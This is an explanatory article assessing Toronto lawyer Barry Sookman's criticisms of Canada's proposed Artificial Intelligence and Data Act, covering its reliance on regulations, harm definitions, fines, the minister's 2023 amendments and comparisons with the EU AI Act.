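# Barry Sookman's critique of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

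## Who is Barry Sookman, and what would AIDA have done?

Barry Sookman is a Toronto technology lawyer who became one of the most detailed critics of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a proposed Canadian law on AI in the private sector. AIDA was part of Bill C-27, a 2022 federal bill that would also have enacted a new privacy statute, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), and created a tribunal for privacy cases. According to the bill's official page, Parliament of Canada's *C-27* (2022), the government introduced it on 16 June 2022 and the House of Commons sent it to committee on 24 April 2023. It was still there when the session ended on 6 January 2025, so AIDA never became law. Sookman's central complaint was that the bill left almost everything important to rules that one ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), would write later.

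### Career and interests

The law firm McCarthy Tétrault lists Sookman as senior counsel in its Toronto office and says he formerly headed its intellectual property group for six years. He wrote an eight-volume treatise on computer, internet and e-commerce law and has taught intellectual property as an adjunct professor at Osgoode Hall Law School. His website biography says he appeared before the House of Commons industry and technology committee (INDU) in 2017, on Canada's anti-spam law, and in 2018, on copyright, years before the committee took up AIDA. He also blogs on these subjects. In January 2023 he posted a long analysis of the bill, *AIDA's Regulation of AI in Canada*, which he still cited in 2026.

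Much of Sookman's practice is negotiating technology contracts for licences, outsourcing and cloud computing. The parties to such contracts would have had to agree on who carried AIDA's duties. In *AI Regulation in Canada*, the text of his second appearance on AI before INDU, Sookman (2026) said that he had negotiated hundreds of agreements, many of them against a background of laws and guidelines that included AIDA while it was pending. He said that prospective laws of this kind prolong negotiations. His view comes from direct experience on the side of those who would have paid to comply.

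His copyright clients are easier to identify. Barry Sookman's *Intellectual property lawyer*, a page about that side of his practice, reproduces legal directory entries that name Music Canada, the land-records company Teranet, and the international federations of film producers and of the recording industry. Most of these are rights holders, who have more at stake in whether AI developers must pay for the works they train on than in anything AIDA contained. The same page describes him as an adviser on AI training and copyright but names no AI developer as a client. His biography lists two 2023 Federal Court cases between Facebook and Canada's Privacy Commissioner without identifying which side he represented.

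He also sits on the advisory council of a think tank, the Macdonald-Laurier Institute (2024), which published his paper against the amended bill, *Pulling the Plug on Federal AI Laws*. According to a notice at the front of the paper, he worked independently and his opinions are not necessarily the institute's. At the 2026 hearing, he told INDU's members that he was appearing "in my personal capacity only". These connections are relevant to assessing his critique, but most of what he said about AIDA can be checked against the text of the bill.

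### Bills and regulations in Canada

A government bill usually starts in the House of Commons. After it is introduced, members debate its general purpose and vote on it at second reading. A committee then hears witnesses and reviews the bill clause by clause, and can amend it, before the full House considers it again at report stage and third reading. The Senate repeats the process, and the bill becomes law when it receives Royal Assent, the formal approval given in the monarch's name. Bill C-27 got as far as the House committee, INDU, which opened its hearings on 26 September 2023. Sookman testified on 28 November, at INDU's eleventh meeting on the bill.

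A statute and any later change to it must go through that whole process. Regulations are as binding as a statute, but the cabinet or a minister makes them under a power that a statute grants, and Parliament does not vote on them. (Canadian statutes call the cabinet in this role the "Governor in Council".) Lawyers use the term "framework legislation" for a statute that sets up powers and duties but leaves their content to regulations. Critics call it "shell legislation".

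The government chose this form because AI changes quickly and a cabinet can revise a regulation faster than Parliament can amend an act. The preamble to Bill C-27 called for "an agile regulatory framework", and the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* described AIDA as "the first step towards a new regulatory system". In *Regulating AI in Canada*, the University of Ottawa law professor Teresa Scassa (2023) wrote that the government pursued agility by leaving many core terms and obligations to regulations and by keeping oversight in the minister's office. She also noted that AIDA surprised many people. The privacy parts of Bill C-27 reworked an earlier bill that had died before the 2021 election, but the government had held no public consultation on an AI statute. The prime minister's written instructions to the industry minister in December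 2021 had mentioned AI only in connection with standards, innovation and research.

### What AIDA required

Part 1 of AIDA covered private-sector AI systems only in the course of international or interprovincial trade. It excluded federal government institutions and any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies, according to *Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), the Library of Parliament's neutral summary for legislators. The cabinet could extend the second exclusion to other federal or provincial bodies by regulation.

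Four definitions largely determined what AIDA would have covered. AIDA defined an *artificial intelligence system* as a technological system that worked at least partly autonomously, processed data related to human activities, and used "a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning or another technique" to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. The words "another technique" made this definition very broad, and it applied regardless of how powerful or risky a system was.

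The bill defined *harm* as injury to an individual's body or mind, damage to that person's property, or economic loss. In his January 2023 post, Sookman objected that "any scintilla of harm" would meet this definition. He was right about the wording, which set no minimum. The cabinet could have set a threshold through other rules, but the bill did not require it to.

*Biased output* meant content, or a decision, recommendation or prediction, that treated an individual adversely and without justification on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race, sex, age or disability. The adverse treatment could be direct or indirect. The definition excluded output whose purpose and effect were to prevent or reduce a disadvantage that a group suffers on one of those grounds.

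The fourth term, *high-impact system*, determined how much of the act applied to anyone. The bill defined it as an AI system that met the criteria in the regulations, but gave no criteria itself.

Under the bill, anyone who designed or developed a system, made it available for use or managed its operation was responsible for it, so a single product could have several responsible persons. Sections 6 to 12 set out their duties and, in some cases, those of people who supplied or processed data for AI systems. The table follows the accounts by Charland and colleagues and by Scassa, and separates what the bill stated from what it left open.

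| Duty | What the bill stated | What it left to regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymized data (section 6) | Anyone who uses such data in AI work must have measures for how they anonymize, use and manage it | The content of the measures (cabinet) |
| Assessment (section 7) | The person responsible for any AI system must assess whether it is high-impact | The criteria, and the method of assessment (cabinet) |
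| Mitigation (section 8) | For a high-impact system, measures to identify, assess and mitigate risks of harm or biased output | The content of the measures (cabinet) |
| Monitoring (section 9) | For a high-impact system, measures to check compliance with the mitigation measures and whether they work | The content of the measures (cabinet) |
| Records (section 10) | A general description of the measures, and the reasons behind the assessment | The details, and any further records (minister) |
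| Publication (section 11) | For a high-impact system, a plain-language web page on its use, its outputs and the mitigation measures | Time and manner, and any further contents (minister) |
| Notice (section 12) | For a high-impact system, notice to the minister "as soon as feasible" if its use causes or is likely to cause material harm | The meaning of "material harm" (cabinet) and the rules for the notice (minister) |

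Sookman summed up the act by saying that it left all of the obligations on AI systems to future regulations, and he compared it to "morphable puzzle pieces with no pictures of the puzzle on the box". Taken literally, this is a slight overstatement, because section 11 listed most of what a published description had to contain, and a company could have started drafting one from the bill alone. But section 11 and the three sections on mitigation, monitoring and reporting applied only to high-impact systems, and nobody could tell whom they bound until the cabinet set the criteria for "high-impact".

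The minister could enforce these duties through orders, including an order to stop using a dangerous system, and could delegate most powers to an AI and Data Commissioner inside the ministry. Breaches could lead to heavy fines. Part 2 of the act, by contrast, created criminal offences that applied to every AI system, high-impact or not, and did not depend on regulations to define them. One offence was possessing or using personal information for AI purposes while knowing or believing that it came from a crime. Others covered making a system available that then caused serious harm or substantial loss, if the person knew of the danger, was reckless about it, or intended to defraud the public.

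### A résumé-screening tool under the bill

A hypothetical Toronto company sells employers across Canada a program for sorting job applications. A machine learning model scores each résumé and recommends whom to interview. In the summer of 2022, the company's lawyer reads AIDA to find out what the company would have to do.

The lawyer could find some of the answers in AIDA. The program uses machine learning on data about people's working lives and produces recommendations, so it is an AI system. The company is responsible for it because it designs the program and sells it across provincial borders. An employer that manages the program's operation might also be responsible, if it does so in the course of interprovincial or international trade. If the model scores women lower than equally qualified men without justification, its recommendations are biased output. If the company adds a feature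 that offsets a disadvantage some group already faces, and the feature works, the exception should cover it. An applicant who loses a salary because of a bad score has arguably suffered economic loss, and therefore harm.

The lawyer could not have found out whether the program was high-impact. The bill gave no list or examples, and section 7 required the company to make its assessment "in accordance with the regulations", but no regulations existed. A cautious lawyer might have guessed that hiring software would qualify, which would have matched the government's later plans. Hemmadi (2023), in *Champagne pledges to spell out types of AI applications new law will cover*, reported that the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, had promised amendments that would cover tools for employment decisions, and Sookman's 2024 paper gives résumé screening as an example. But Champagne made that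 promise more than fifteen months after the bill was introduced, and the original text would have let the cabinet decide either way.

The company's duties under Part 1 depended heavily on whether the program was high-impact. If it was not, the company had to record the reasons for its assessment and, if it had trained the model on anonymized applications, have measures in place for handling that data. Part 1 required little else. If the program was high-impact, the company also had to mitigate, monitor, publish and report.

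If it was, section 8 would have required the company to reduce the risk of biased output. But the bill did not specify how large a gap between men's and women's scores was acceptable, whether testing had to come before the first sale, or how often to repeat it, so an engineer could not have turned the section into a test plan. The public description would have been easier to write. The company could have stated that the program ranks applicants for interview and produces scores and recommendations, and explained what it does about bias. Only the deadline, the format and any extra contents would have had to wait.

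Suppose that after the model has been on the market for a year, the company discovers that it has been marking down applicants over fifty, and that several hundred of them missed interviews as a result. Section 12 required a report to the minister if the harm was material, but the bill did not define "material." The company would have had to decide whether a missed interview qualified, given that the applicant might not have got the job anyway. Section 12 also mentioned only harm, not biased output, so the company would have had to decide whether age bias with no provable loss required a report at all.

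If the company had trained its model on résumés it knew someone had stolen from a competitor, the lawyer could at least have advised firmly that this would be an offence under section 38, whatever the regulations eventually said about high-impact systems. But even section 38 would have had no force until the cabinet set a date for it.

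## Why did Sookman say AIDA gave the government too much power?

In his January 2023 post, Sookman questioned how members of Parliament could meaningfully debate Bill C-27 without knowing what AIDA's eventual rules would be. He wrote that the bill gave the minister "unfettered discretion" over which systems to regulate, how much harm or risk justified regulation, who would owe duties and what those duties would be, how to weigh those duties against rights such as free expression, and the size of administrative monetary penalties, which a regulator imposes itself, without a criminal prosecution.

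He was wrong that the minister would have held most of that discretion. The cabinet would have set the criteria for high-impact systems and, according to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, the scheme for administrative penalties. The minister could have made regulations alone only on some procedural matters. ISED would presumably have drafted the cabinet's regulations too, so the practical difference may have been small, but other ministers would have had a say.

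AIDA left some politically difficult questions open. Sookman pointed out that the cabinet could have used the act against online harms such as disinformation by designating the AI systems that spread them as high-impact. The European Union had passed a separate statute on online platforms, while the Canadian government had struggled to find a consensus on one. He thought that elected members should decide how to balance action against online harms with free speech, and perhaps also how AI developers may use copyright works. His concern about speech was realistic, since two months later the government named online content recommendation systems as an example of what it might regulate.

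### The flower pot and the product safety act

AIDA's definition of harm had no minimum, so Sookman argued that the act could apply to everything from dangerous robots to a robot vacuum that breaks a flower pot. He also thought that basic cruise control would count as an AI system.

Sookman overstated the case when he wrote that any scintilla of potential harm would be enough to trigger regulation. The maker of a robot vacuum would have had to do little more than record an assessment until the cabinet wrote high-impact criteria that covered household robots.

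Some sections also had their own thresholds, such as material harm for the duty to notify the minister, but the duty to mitigate covered any "risks of harm". The minister could halt a high-impact system that posed "a serious risk of imminent harm". Here "serious" describes the risk rather than the harm. Read literally, the phrase would cover a high-impact system that was very likely to cause minor harm, such as a broken flower pot, within the hour.

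The example therefore shows how far the cabinet could have gone, and the definitions set no limit on its power. Businesses had the same worry. Rachel Curran of Meta told INDU in February 2024 that there was "no threshold for harm in the bill", according to openparliament.ca (2024).

Sookman contrasted AIDA with the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act, which defines the danger it targets as an "unreasonable hazard" that arises from a product's normal or foreseeable use and may reasonably be expected to kill someone or harm their health. A broken flower pot would not qualify unless someone was likely to get hurt. The European Union's draft AI Act also included criteria for adding new systems to its high-risk list, such as how widely people used a system and whether they could realistically opt out.

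The comparison also supports the government's case. Sookman acknowledged that the product safety act gives its minister very broad powers to make regulations, more than 35 of which were in force when he wrote, and that it also leaves administrative penalties to regulation. He conceded that AIDA's structure was "somewhat similar" to the federal regimes for food, drugs and hazardous products, but said those statutes define what they regulate much better. His complaint on this point was therefore about a missing definition, which Parliament could have added in a paragraph.

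Sookman complained that the bill let the government decide which people in the AI industry would have responsibilities. But in the same post he also objected that the bill delegated too little, because it had "hard coded" the definition of a responsible person. He said regulations might therefore be unable to treat a cloud provider or an open-source volunteer more lightly than the company selling the finished product.

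### Was the delegation unconstitutional?

Sookman wrote that the Supreme Court of Canada had acknowledged Parliament's broad power to delegate, citing its 2021 decision on the federal carbon-pricing law, *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act*. But he drew his argument that AIDA gave the government too much power from Justice Suzanne Côté's dissent in that case. She wrote that legislatures debate contentious policy in public in a way that courts and executive bodies do not, and that "No discretion may be legally unfettered."

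Côté's dissent does not bind any court, and six of the nine judges upheld the carbon-pricing law. She also objected to the cabinet's power to amend parts of that law. AIDA as introduced contained no such power and would only have let the cabinet fill gaps in the statute.

Sookman also quoted, by way of Côté, a line from *Hodge v. The Queen*, an 1883 decision of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal. He presented it as a warning that delegated authority without details and machinery "might become oppressive, or absolutely fail". The judges were making nearly the opposite point when they upheld Ontario's delegation of liquor rules to local commissioners. They reasoned that a legislature that could not delegate would have to provide for every detail itself, and that this attempt might become oppressive or fail.

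Sookman also cited *Gundy v. United States*, a 2019 US Supreme Court case. Under that court's precedents, a statute that delegates power must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives it. This rule comes from the US Constitution and does not apply in Canada. It is also lenient. The court has struck down federal statutes for breaking it only in 1935, and it upheld the delegation in *Gundy*. AIDA's stated purposes and its references to harm and biased output might have been enough to satisfy the rule.

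So these authorities would have been little help in a court challenge. They support a political claim about which decisions Parliament should keep for itself, and Sookman mostly used them that way. He separately questioned whether the federal government's constitutional power over trade and commerce extends to a technology found in almost every product, but he did not try to settle the question.

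### The hearing of 28 November 2023

Sookman testified at the 99th meeting of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, apparently his only appearance on the bill. He spent most of his five-minute opening statement on AIDA, which he called "fundamentally flawed".

Sookman argued that a law on an emerging technology like AI should protect the public from significant risks while promoting innovation. Members of Parliament and the public should be able to tell what it regulates and how it will apply. It should also respect parliamentary sovereignty and the division of powers between Ottawa and the provinces, and its regulatory framework should be efficient and accountable. He said AIDA "either fails or its impact is unknowable in every respect".

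Sookman spent most of his statement arguing that nobody could judge the bill. It did not define high-impact systems and had no guiding principles, so the committee could not know what the public would be protected from or what conduct would lead to heavy fines. He called the bill "unintelligible" and "an affront to parliamentary sovereignty", and asked whether Parliament would next allow "fiat by regulation" for quantum computing, blockchain or the climate crisis. He also warned that Canada, a "middle country" whose AI entrepreneurs depend on American models such as ChatGPT, would be taking a risk by legislating before its main trading partners.

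"Unintelligible" was a fair description of most of Part 1, but not of the criminal offences in Part 2.

Sookman's testimony was soon out of date. He had seen only a letter that described the proposed AIDA amendments in general terms, and the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent the committee their full text in a letter dated the day Sookman testified. When Brian Masse, a member of the committee, asked how witnesses could prepare under these conditions, Sookman said that the committee would get a couple of weeks to review something that needed a year or more. He advised dropping AIDA, studying the subject and introducing a proper bill. The government expected to spend two years on regulations anyway, he said, so "We won't lose any time". This assumes that a new bill could have passed within those two years and that its regulations would have taken little time.

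### Who would enforce the act?

AIDA would have put policy, rule-making and enforcement in one ministry, ISED. Sookman cited Mardi Witzel's argument, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, that good regulators make decisions at arm's length from politics. ISED would not have met that standard, and it was also responsible for promoting the industry it would regulate. At the hearing, Sookman predicted a "bloated and unaccountable bureaucracy".

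The AI and Data Commissioner would not have changed this, because the post would have gone to an ISED official. The Privacy Commissioner, by contrast, reports to Parliament. The Library of Parliament notes that the minister could not delegate the power to make regulations, a limit Sookman did not mention to the committee.

Sookman told the committee that the Commissioner would have the power "to shut down businesses and to levy substantial fines". The first part reasonably describes what an order to stop using a system would do to a company with one product. The second part does not distinguish between two kinds of penalty. A court would have imposed AIDA's multimillion-dollar fines, after a prosecution in which the company could argue that it had exercised due diligence. The Commissioner could have imposed only administrative monetary penalties, and only if the cabinet created a scheme for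 them and gave the Commissioner that role. In *AIDA* (2023), the written version of the statement, which he posted the next day, Sookman wrote more accurately that the Commissioner could "impose penalties (AMPs)".

The table below adapts the comparison of maximum fines in his January post, with the AIDA rows corrected to match the bill.

| Offence by an organization, prosecuted by indictment | Maximum fine |
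|---|---|
| AIDA: breaching sections 6 to 12, or obstructing or misleading the minister | The greater of $10 million and 3% of gross global revenue |
| AIDA: using illegally obtained personal information, or making a dangerous system available | The greater of $25 million and 5% of gross global revenue |
| Canada Consumer Product Safety Act: most contraventions | $5 million |
| Hazardous Products Act: any contravention | $5 million |
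| Food and Drugs Act: most offences on therapeutic products | $5 million |
| Food and Drugs Act: misleading the minister about such products, or causing a serious risk of injury to health | No fixed limit |

AIDA set the maximum fine for breaching the duties in Part 1 at $10 million or 3% of revenue, whichever was greater, and for the most serious offences at the greater of $25 million or 5%. Sookman joined the amounts with "and", as if a court could add them together. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, the maximums were $30 million and $50 million. The flat amounts mattered more to small firms, because any company with revenue below about $333 million faced the same $10 million ceiling for breaching Part 1. That was half the annual revenue of a company that took in $20 million. This supports his warning that penalties meant to frighten foreign multinationals also threatened Canadian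 start-ups, although courts rarely impose the maximum.

His figures overstate the contrast with other safety laws. As the last row shows, the Food and Drugs Act sets no maximum fine for some of its most serious offences. His $5 million figure for the product safety act excluded several offences, including knowingly selling a dangerous product, for which that act also leaves the amount to the court. AIDA's fines were clearly higher for ordinary breaches, such as failing to keep proper records, but for the worst conduct the older statutes could in theory have been just as severe.

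### Appeals and judicial review

Sookman objected that AIDA gave companies no right to appeal the minister's orders, whereas the product safety act at least lets a company ask for a review of a recall order. He was correct that the bill included no right of appeal. A company ordered to withdraw its only product would have had to comply, and the minister could have filed the order in the Federal Court, making it enforceable as an order of that court.

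A company could probably still have asked the Federal Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether an official acted lawfully and reasonably. Judicial review is ordinarily available against decisions that federal ministers make under a statute, and nothing in AIDA excluded it. At the hearing, Sookman was careful to say that the Commissioner was not subject to any "express" judicial oversight. But judges usually defer more to officials in judicial review than in an appeal. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Vavilov*, Canadian judges normally ask only whether an official's decision was reasonable, but where a statute grants an appeal, they decide questions of law for themselves. Because AIDA left so many terms undefined, this difference could have changed the outcome of some cases.

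There might have been a separate appeal process for administrative penalties. Section 29, as set out in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023), would have let the cabinet make regulations "respecting reviews or appeals" of these penalties, but would not have required it to. Anyone a court convicted under AIDA could have appealed in the usual way.

### The government's case for "agile" regulation

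On 13 March 2023, the Government of Canada published its Companion Document to explain how AIDA would work. The government said its aim was "not to entrap good faith actors or to chill innovation", as quoted by the law firm Gowling WLG. It also promised "an agile approach", which meant developing and evaluating regulations and guidelines, according to a summary on the legal website JD Supra. Regulations could give designers, developers and operators different responsibilities, and the government said it would avoid overregulating open-source models and researchers.

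The document also gave some details that the bill lacked. In his April 2023 reply, Sookman listed the factors that the government said it might use to identify high-impact systems, including the severity of potential harm, the scale of use, whether people could opt out, imbalances of power or age, and whether another law already dealt with the risk. The examples included systems that screen people for jobs or services, biometric systems and tools for making harmful deepfakes. The government planned six months of consultation, twelve months of drafting, three more months of consultation and three to finalize the rules, so AIDA would not take effect before 2025.

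Sookman called the government's companion document to AIDA an "information and marketing document" with no legal force. A later minister could have ignored it. He asked whether Parliament would ever replace the Income Tax Act with a shell and a companion document explaining the government's intentions, leaving the minister to decide who pays tax, what counts as income and which deductions to allow.

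The analogy is vivid but a little unfair. Legislators have been defining income for more than a century, and nobody had comparable experience with AI in 2022. Product safety law, which Sookman himself had used in January, is a closer comparison, and regulations set many of the requirements there.

His other points are harder to answer. The planned consultations would have been much longer than the 60-day comment period he had feared in January, but they could not have changed the act's basic structure. Several of the factors closely resemble the criteria in the European draft, which weakens the government's case by showing that officials could already state general principles for choosing high-impact systems. Parliament could have written those principles into AIDA and still let the cabinet update the list of systems as the technology changed.

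### Other critics of the bill

Many others made the same criticism. Sookman quoted Scassa, who compared AIDA's enforcement provisions to "a rough draft sketched out on a cocktail napkin" and warned against confusing "agile" with "slapdash". The lawyer John Beardwood called the draft "so thin on content" that it was premature. Even after the Companion Document came out, Thompson (2023) wrote for the law firm Dentons, in *Canadian government releases companion document to proposed AI law*, that AIDA as drafted "lacks substance".

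Scassa thought AIDA's definition of harm was too narrow because it covered harm to individuals but not to groups. Sookman replied that other federal safety laws also focus on individuals and that the omission might be deliberate.

Kristen Thomasen, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, testified alongside Sookman on 28 November for the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, a charity that promotes equality. She agreed that Parliament should separate AIDA from the privacy bill and rethink it, and that failing to define "high-impact system" was a serious flaw. But if the bill went ahead anyway, she wanted the committee to remove the high-impact threshold and let regulations develop differently for different systems. She thought a single high threshold undermined the flexibility the government said it wanted.

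That would have given regulators broader authority than the bill did, and Sookman already thought they had too much. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Thomasen acknowledged the critique of AIDA's structure when she told members that, under the bill as it stood, "greater refinement and instruction" would come from the regulations and the minister. She mainly wanted the act to cover harm to groups as well as individuals, including people whom an algorithm disadvantages by using a stand-in for race or sex, such as a postal code.

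## Did the minister's amendments answer him, and why did the bill die?

Champagne, the industry minister, proposed his amendments to AIDA in two letters to INDU. The first, dated 3 October 2023, proposed defining high-impact systems through a schedule, a list of classes attached to the act. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall within a listed class. In the annex, ISED (2023) listed seven classes and said the cabinet could change them as technology evolved, but gave no criteria for doing so. It also outlined duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

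On 28 November, just before Sookman gave his opening statement, the Conservative member Rick Perkins complained that the committee still did not have the wording of the amendments. The committee had extended its study by six weeks on the understanding that it would see the text before it turned to AIDA, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023). The chair promised to ask the department. The text came in the second letter, dated the same day.

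Sookman responded to the first letter in a post on 12 November and to the full text in another on 20 December. His June 2024 paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute repeats most of the December post. He called the amended act "AIDA 2.0".

### The seven classes

The government said its amendments would bring AIDA closer to the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. That act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. The table compares the seven Canadian classes with the nearest high-risk uses in the EU act as adopted.

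| Class in AIDA 2.0 | What it covered | Nearest high-risk uses in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Decisions on hiring, pay, promotion, training, transfer or dismissal | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, assigning tasks and monitoring workers |
| Services | Whether to serve a person, with what, at what cost and in what order | Essential public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, emergency calls |
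| Biometrics | Identifying people, except to confirm identity with consent; assessing behaviour or state of mind | Remote identification, sorting people by sensitive traits, emotion recognition |
| Online content | Moderating content or deciding its prominence | None |
| Health care and emergency services | Any use in these fields, except as a medical device | Emergency triage, eligibility for public health care, many medical devices |
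| Courts and tribunals | Decisions about a person who is a party to a case | Helping judges to research and apply the law |
| Police | Helping officers to enforce the law | Five specific uses, such as lie detection and judging the reliability of evidence |

Sookman complained that the classes were vague and broader than their European counterparts, which is true of most of them. But the EU also lists education, critical infrastructure and border control, which had no separate class in AIDA 2.0. He also welcomed some classes, saying at the November hearing that he was "very pleased" to see new areas such as courts and criminal investigations, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #99 for Industry, Science and Technology*.

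### What the new text fixed

In his 12 November post, Sookman objected that the government had no criteria for adding classes. The text that arrived sixteen days later had some. Before changing the list, the cabinet would have to take into account:

- the risk of adverse impacts on the economy, society and individuals, including their health, safety and human rights
- how severe and widespread those impacts were
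- the social and economic circumstances of the people affected
- whether another federal or provincial law already regulated the use adequately.

Sookman called this "a significant improvement to the Bill". But he pointed out that the cabinet only had to consider these factors, so it could still list a use that another law already regulated well. The factors did not include the effect of regulation on innovation or trade, and they did not apply to the seven initial classes.

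Sookman read the text correctly, although a duty to take something into account has some legal force. A court could strike down a regulation if the cabinet had ignored one of the factors, but would be unlikely to second-guess how much weight the cabinet gave each one. The EU act goes further by letting the European Commission add a high-risk use only if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. A similar sentence in AIDA would have largely met his objection.

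Sookman also objected that a system on the list was high-impact whether or not it could harm anyone. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry replied, in a guide attached to the November letter, that a low-risk use would need "correspondingly minimal mitigation effort". The draft partly supports that, because a company with few risks to reduce would have needed few mitigation measures, but it would still have had to assess possible impacts, include whatever human-oversight features the regulations required, write a manual and keep records.

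His third objection was that no principles guided the regulations. The draft listed eight requirements a company had to meet before releasing a high-impact system, and all but one, a duty to test whether the mitigation measures worked, depended on regulations. Under other sections, companies and the AI and Data Commissioner had to consider the size of a business, but the cabinet had no similar duty when it wrote the regulations. The hypothetical résumé-screening company could have learned from the draft that its program was high-impact, but its engineers still could not have written a test plan.

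Sookman gave the amendments too little credit in other respects. Under them, the minister could halt a dangerous system only if it posed a risk of "imminent and serious harm", so the power would not have covered his example of a robot vacuum breaking a flower pot. The government also dropped the duty to assess whether each AI system was high-impact, a change he had welcomed in November. The vacuum's maker would probably have had no duties under Part 1 unless the Commissioner asked for an assessment.

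Sookman wrote that the amendments did "nothing" to make the Commissioner independent of ISED. In fact, they moved the power to investigate from the minister to the Commissioner and required the Commissioner to refuse a ministerial request for an audit if there were no reasonable grounds for it. But the Commissioner would still have worked inside ISED, and the minister would have kept the power to order systems off the market. The minister would also have exercised the Commissioner's powers while the post was vacant.

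### A gym membership under two laws

A program that offers each gym customer a personal membership price would be high-impact under AIDA 2.0, which covered decisions about the "type or cost of services to be provided to an individual". A software company selling the program to gyms across Canada would have to assess its possible adverse effects, take measures against harm and biased output, test those measures, and make sure the program worked reliably. A gym chain using it in several provinces would have to keep testing the measures, have staff oversee the program, collect feedback from users and publish a description.

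The program would not be high-risk under the EU act. The European category covers only essential services, such as public benefits, credit and some insurance. Even a system used for one of these can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only a minor task, such as sorting documents, and does not profile people. Sookman noticed that the October letter omitted the word "essential", and the November text did not add it.

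The government had a reason for making the class broad. Its guide cited redlining, in which a business withholds services from people in certain neighbourhoods. A pricing program could similarly charge more in postal codes where many recent immigrants live, and a gym could use one as easily as a bank. But limiting the class to systems that pose a significant risk of harm or biased output would have kept such cases in and left harmless ones out. The cabinet could have narrowed the class later, but companies would have had to wait to find out whether it would.

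### General-purpose systems

AIDA 2.0 defined a general-purpose system as one designed for use, or to be adapted for use, "in many fields and for many purposes and activities". Before releasing one, a company would have had to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, test its safeguards and describe the system's capabilities and limits in plain language. If the system produced text, images, audio or video, the company would have had to make its best efforts to ensure the public could recognize the output as AI-generated, using free software if necessary. A qualified outsider would then have had to check the company's compliance.

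The EU has two levels of duties for general-purpose models, the trained models on which such systems run. The basic duties are to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties, including adversarial testing, cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents.

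The EU act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A computer performing 10¹⁸ of these per second would take about 116 days to reach the threshold.

Sookman's June 2024 paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute wrongly describes the threshold as the number of operations a computer can perform per second. That speed is far beyond any existing computer, so no model would meet the threshold. His December post gives the same figure without the mistake.

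The error does not affect his argument that the EU keeps its heaviest duties for the most powerful models, while AIDA 2.0 gave every general-purpose system the same duties. He was right about the text. The cabinet could have used regulations to treat categories of system differently, but the draft did not require it to. AIDA 2.0 was also stricter in demanding an outside compliance check for every general-purpose system, whereas the EU act does not require an independent audit even for models with systemic risk.

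Some of his examples are less convincing. He thought the definition would probably cover health and fitness apps, shopping recommendations and document scanners. A large language model clearly fits the definition, but an app designed only to track exercise and meals is hard to describe as a system for "many fields".

AIDA 2.0 also required disclosure that a system was AI, whether general-purpose or not, if a person could foreseeably mistake it for a human. Sookman called the goal laudable but warned that constant notices could cause "warning fatigue" and suggested more exceptions. The draft already avoided much of this problem because it required no notice where nobody was likely to be misled.

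### Models and open-source developers

Under the amendments, anyone who supplied a machine learning model for use in a high-impact system would also have had to take measures concerning the training data and the risk of biased output, and prepare a model card, which gives users information about the model. Sookman thought this regulated a technology rather than its applications. He called it a major departure from the EU act, which he said "does not directly target models themselves".

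This is wrong as a general statement about the EU. The final act has a chapter on general-purpose models, and Sookman described duties on their providers in the same December post.

His statement is closer to the truth for other models. If a model can only score résumés, the EU mainly regulates the finished hiring system. The model's supplier must give the system's maker the information and help it needs to comply, unless the model is free and open-source. A summary near the start of his June 2024 paper more accurately says that AIDA would regulate models in some circumstances where the EU would not, but the later passage says that the EU does not directly target models.

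Sookman also feared that the new duties would apply to researchers and open-source volunteers. The draft covered only models made available for use in a high-impact system, and only in international or interprovincial trade, so it probably would not have applied to a student who posted an experimental model online. But it had no exemption for open-source developers, despite the government's assurance in the Companion Document.

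The EU act does exempt providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation and information for companies that build on those models, unless the models pose systemic risk. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Sookman's statement that the EU exempts them from "most" obligations is fair for models without systemic risk.

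AIDA 2.0 could also have caused trouble for companies that used open-source models. If the résumé company had built its program on a free model from abroad, it would have had to ensure that proper measures covered the data used to develop that model. That might have been impossible if the model's developers had never disclosed its training data.

### Online content

Sookman was right that the EU AI Act does not treat content moderation as high-risk. But the EU regulates it through a different statute, the Digital Services Act, which he had described in his November post. That statute requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, and independent auditors check their work.

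The European example therefore supports his view that online harms needed a separate law, but it does not suggest that regulating content moderation would have put Canada out of step with Europe. The Canadian government introduced an online harms bill in February 2024, but it died on the same day as Bill C-27.

### Should Canada have waited?

In the June 2024 paper, Sookman recommended a "wait-and-see" approach and repeated his warning about getting ahead of Canada's trading partners. But Champagne had argued in his November letter that delay would leave AI systems unregulated for many more years, and that expectations would be difficult to change once the technology had spread through society.

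The EU later postponed part of its own law. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 for most of the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

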